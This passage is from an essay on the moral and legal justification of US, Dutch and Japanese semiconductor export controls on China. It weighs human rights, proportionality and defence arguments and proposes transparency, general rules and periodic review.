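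*Export Controls Give ASML and the Netherlands an Opportunity* (2022), a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made a human rights case for the controls to the Dutch public seven weeks after the American rules appeared. The commentary, which first ran in the newspaper de Volkskrant, said that Chinese factories used ASML's machines to make chips for state surveillance as well as weapons, and that people had paid too little attention to human rights as a motive for the controls. It added that ASML could continue most of its sales to China if the Netherlands adopted the controls.

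Neither the Netherlands nor Japan justified its order as a defence of human rights, although EU law would have let the Dutch do so. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the controls are justified on that ground.

Fabre also requires sanctions to be necessary, proportionate and reasonably effective. She argues that a government in doubt should generally hold back, because doing wrongful harm is worse than allowing it. She favours narrow measures against those who, on strong evidence, contribute significantly to abuses. The October 2022 rules instead restricted a whole technology. This approach is poorly suited to surveillance, since many cameras run on older chips that the rules don't restrict.

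One of Barry's criticisms of Fabre supports Washington's position. Barry doubts that a government merely allows harm when its companies trade with an abusive regime, because the government protects the property rights those companies acquire through the trade. His example is natural resources, but the point applies more strongly to a licensed machine such as a scanner, because the Dutch state authorises the particular sale. If so, a government may contribute to harm whether it restricts trade or permits it, and Fabre's case for holding back is much weaker.

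The controls also meet the test of proportionality more easily than the sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War did, because a shortage of advanced chips does not deprive people of food or medicine on that scale. Their effectiveness is less certain. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the restrictions have limited China's access to equipment for next-generation production, but that China is investing more in its own industry while American firms lose market share.

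Another justification is the defence of other countries. Taiwan and Japan are within reach of Chinese forces. If the purpose is to protect them, Japan's agreement carries more weight than Dutch agreement because Japan is one of the countries the controls would defend. A mistaken policy might also worsen Japan's relations with a powerful neighbour, so Japan has reason to be careful about asking for one.

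The Nicaragua judgment limits this argument. The United States said it was helping El Salvador and other neighbours against Nicaraguan interference. The International Court of Justice held that such interference could have justified proportionate countermeasures by the victims, but not by the United States as a third state. A state needs no such defence for refusing to sell a machine if it has no obligation to sell it. But if the controls break trade law, the United States could not easily excuse them as a response to wrongs China had done to other states.

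Defence is also normally a response to an attack that is under way or imminent, whereas the chip controls guard against what Chinese forces might do years from now. A distant danger can justify withholding a machine even if it could not justify bombing the factory. But the more speculative the danger, the less trade a government should stop because of it.

### What would strengthen the rules' standing

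Fuller reasons would help justify the rules to China. The United States is already more open about its reasons than China is. *Just Do It* (2024) describes how China leaves some of its economic sanctions unannounced, partly so that it can appear to comply with WTO rules. The Commerce Department published its reasons in 2022, and anyone could dispute them. But the January understanding remains secret, and China cannot answer the Dutch order's reference to "other, significant implications" for security when nobody has said what they are. The governments could explain why each machine is on their lists without revealing their sources.

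The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* acknowledges that security concerns are real, but argues that governments should limit controls to strategic technologies and audit whether security or protectionism motivates them. An audit of the MATCH Act might start with SMIC's older plants, which the bill covers regardless of what they make. Protecting American firms from competition might be a reason for the allies to share the burden of the controls, but it gives China no reason to accept them.

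Applying the same limits to every country would also help justify the rules. Hayek thought that governments should coerce people only through general rules that are known beforehand and apply equally to all. He distrusted necessity as a test because it makes everyone depend on the opinion of whoever decides what is necessary. The Dutch and Japanese orders are written as general rules, but officials decide each application. If they approve similar sales everywhere except China, the rules are not general in practice. Officials could apply one published test of military use to buyers in every country, and publish how many applications they refuse and on what grounds.

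Circumstances change, so the controls also need regular review. The MATCH Act's five-year expiry is a point in its favour. A serious review would assess whether a machine still matters for weapons and whether China can now make its own. It would also consider the harm to civilian users, as Fung and Gray's weaker duty requires.

The most important improvement would be to state what China could do to have the controls lifted, which the October 2022 rules do not. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, considers a policy that comes closer. The United States and its allies would restrict the tools for making chips, and not only the most advanced ones, so that China kept relying on imported chips and the threat of losing them deterred it. This would work only if suppliers kept selling China chips as long as it kept the peace, because they could not threaten to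 cut off a supply they had already ended. Beijing would resent the dependence, but it would know how to keep its supply. So far it has bargained with its rare earths instead, and the American concession it won in late 2025 required no limit on its armed forces.
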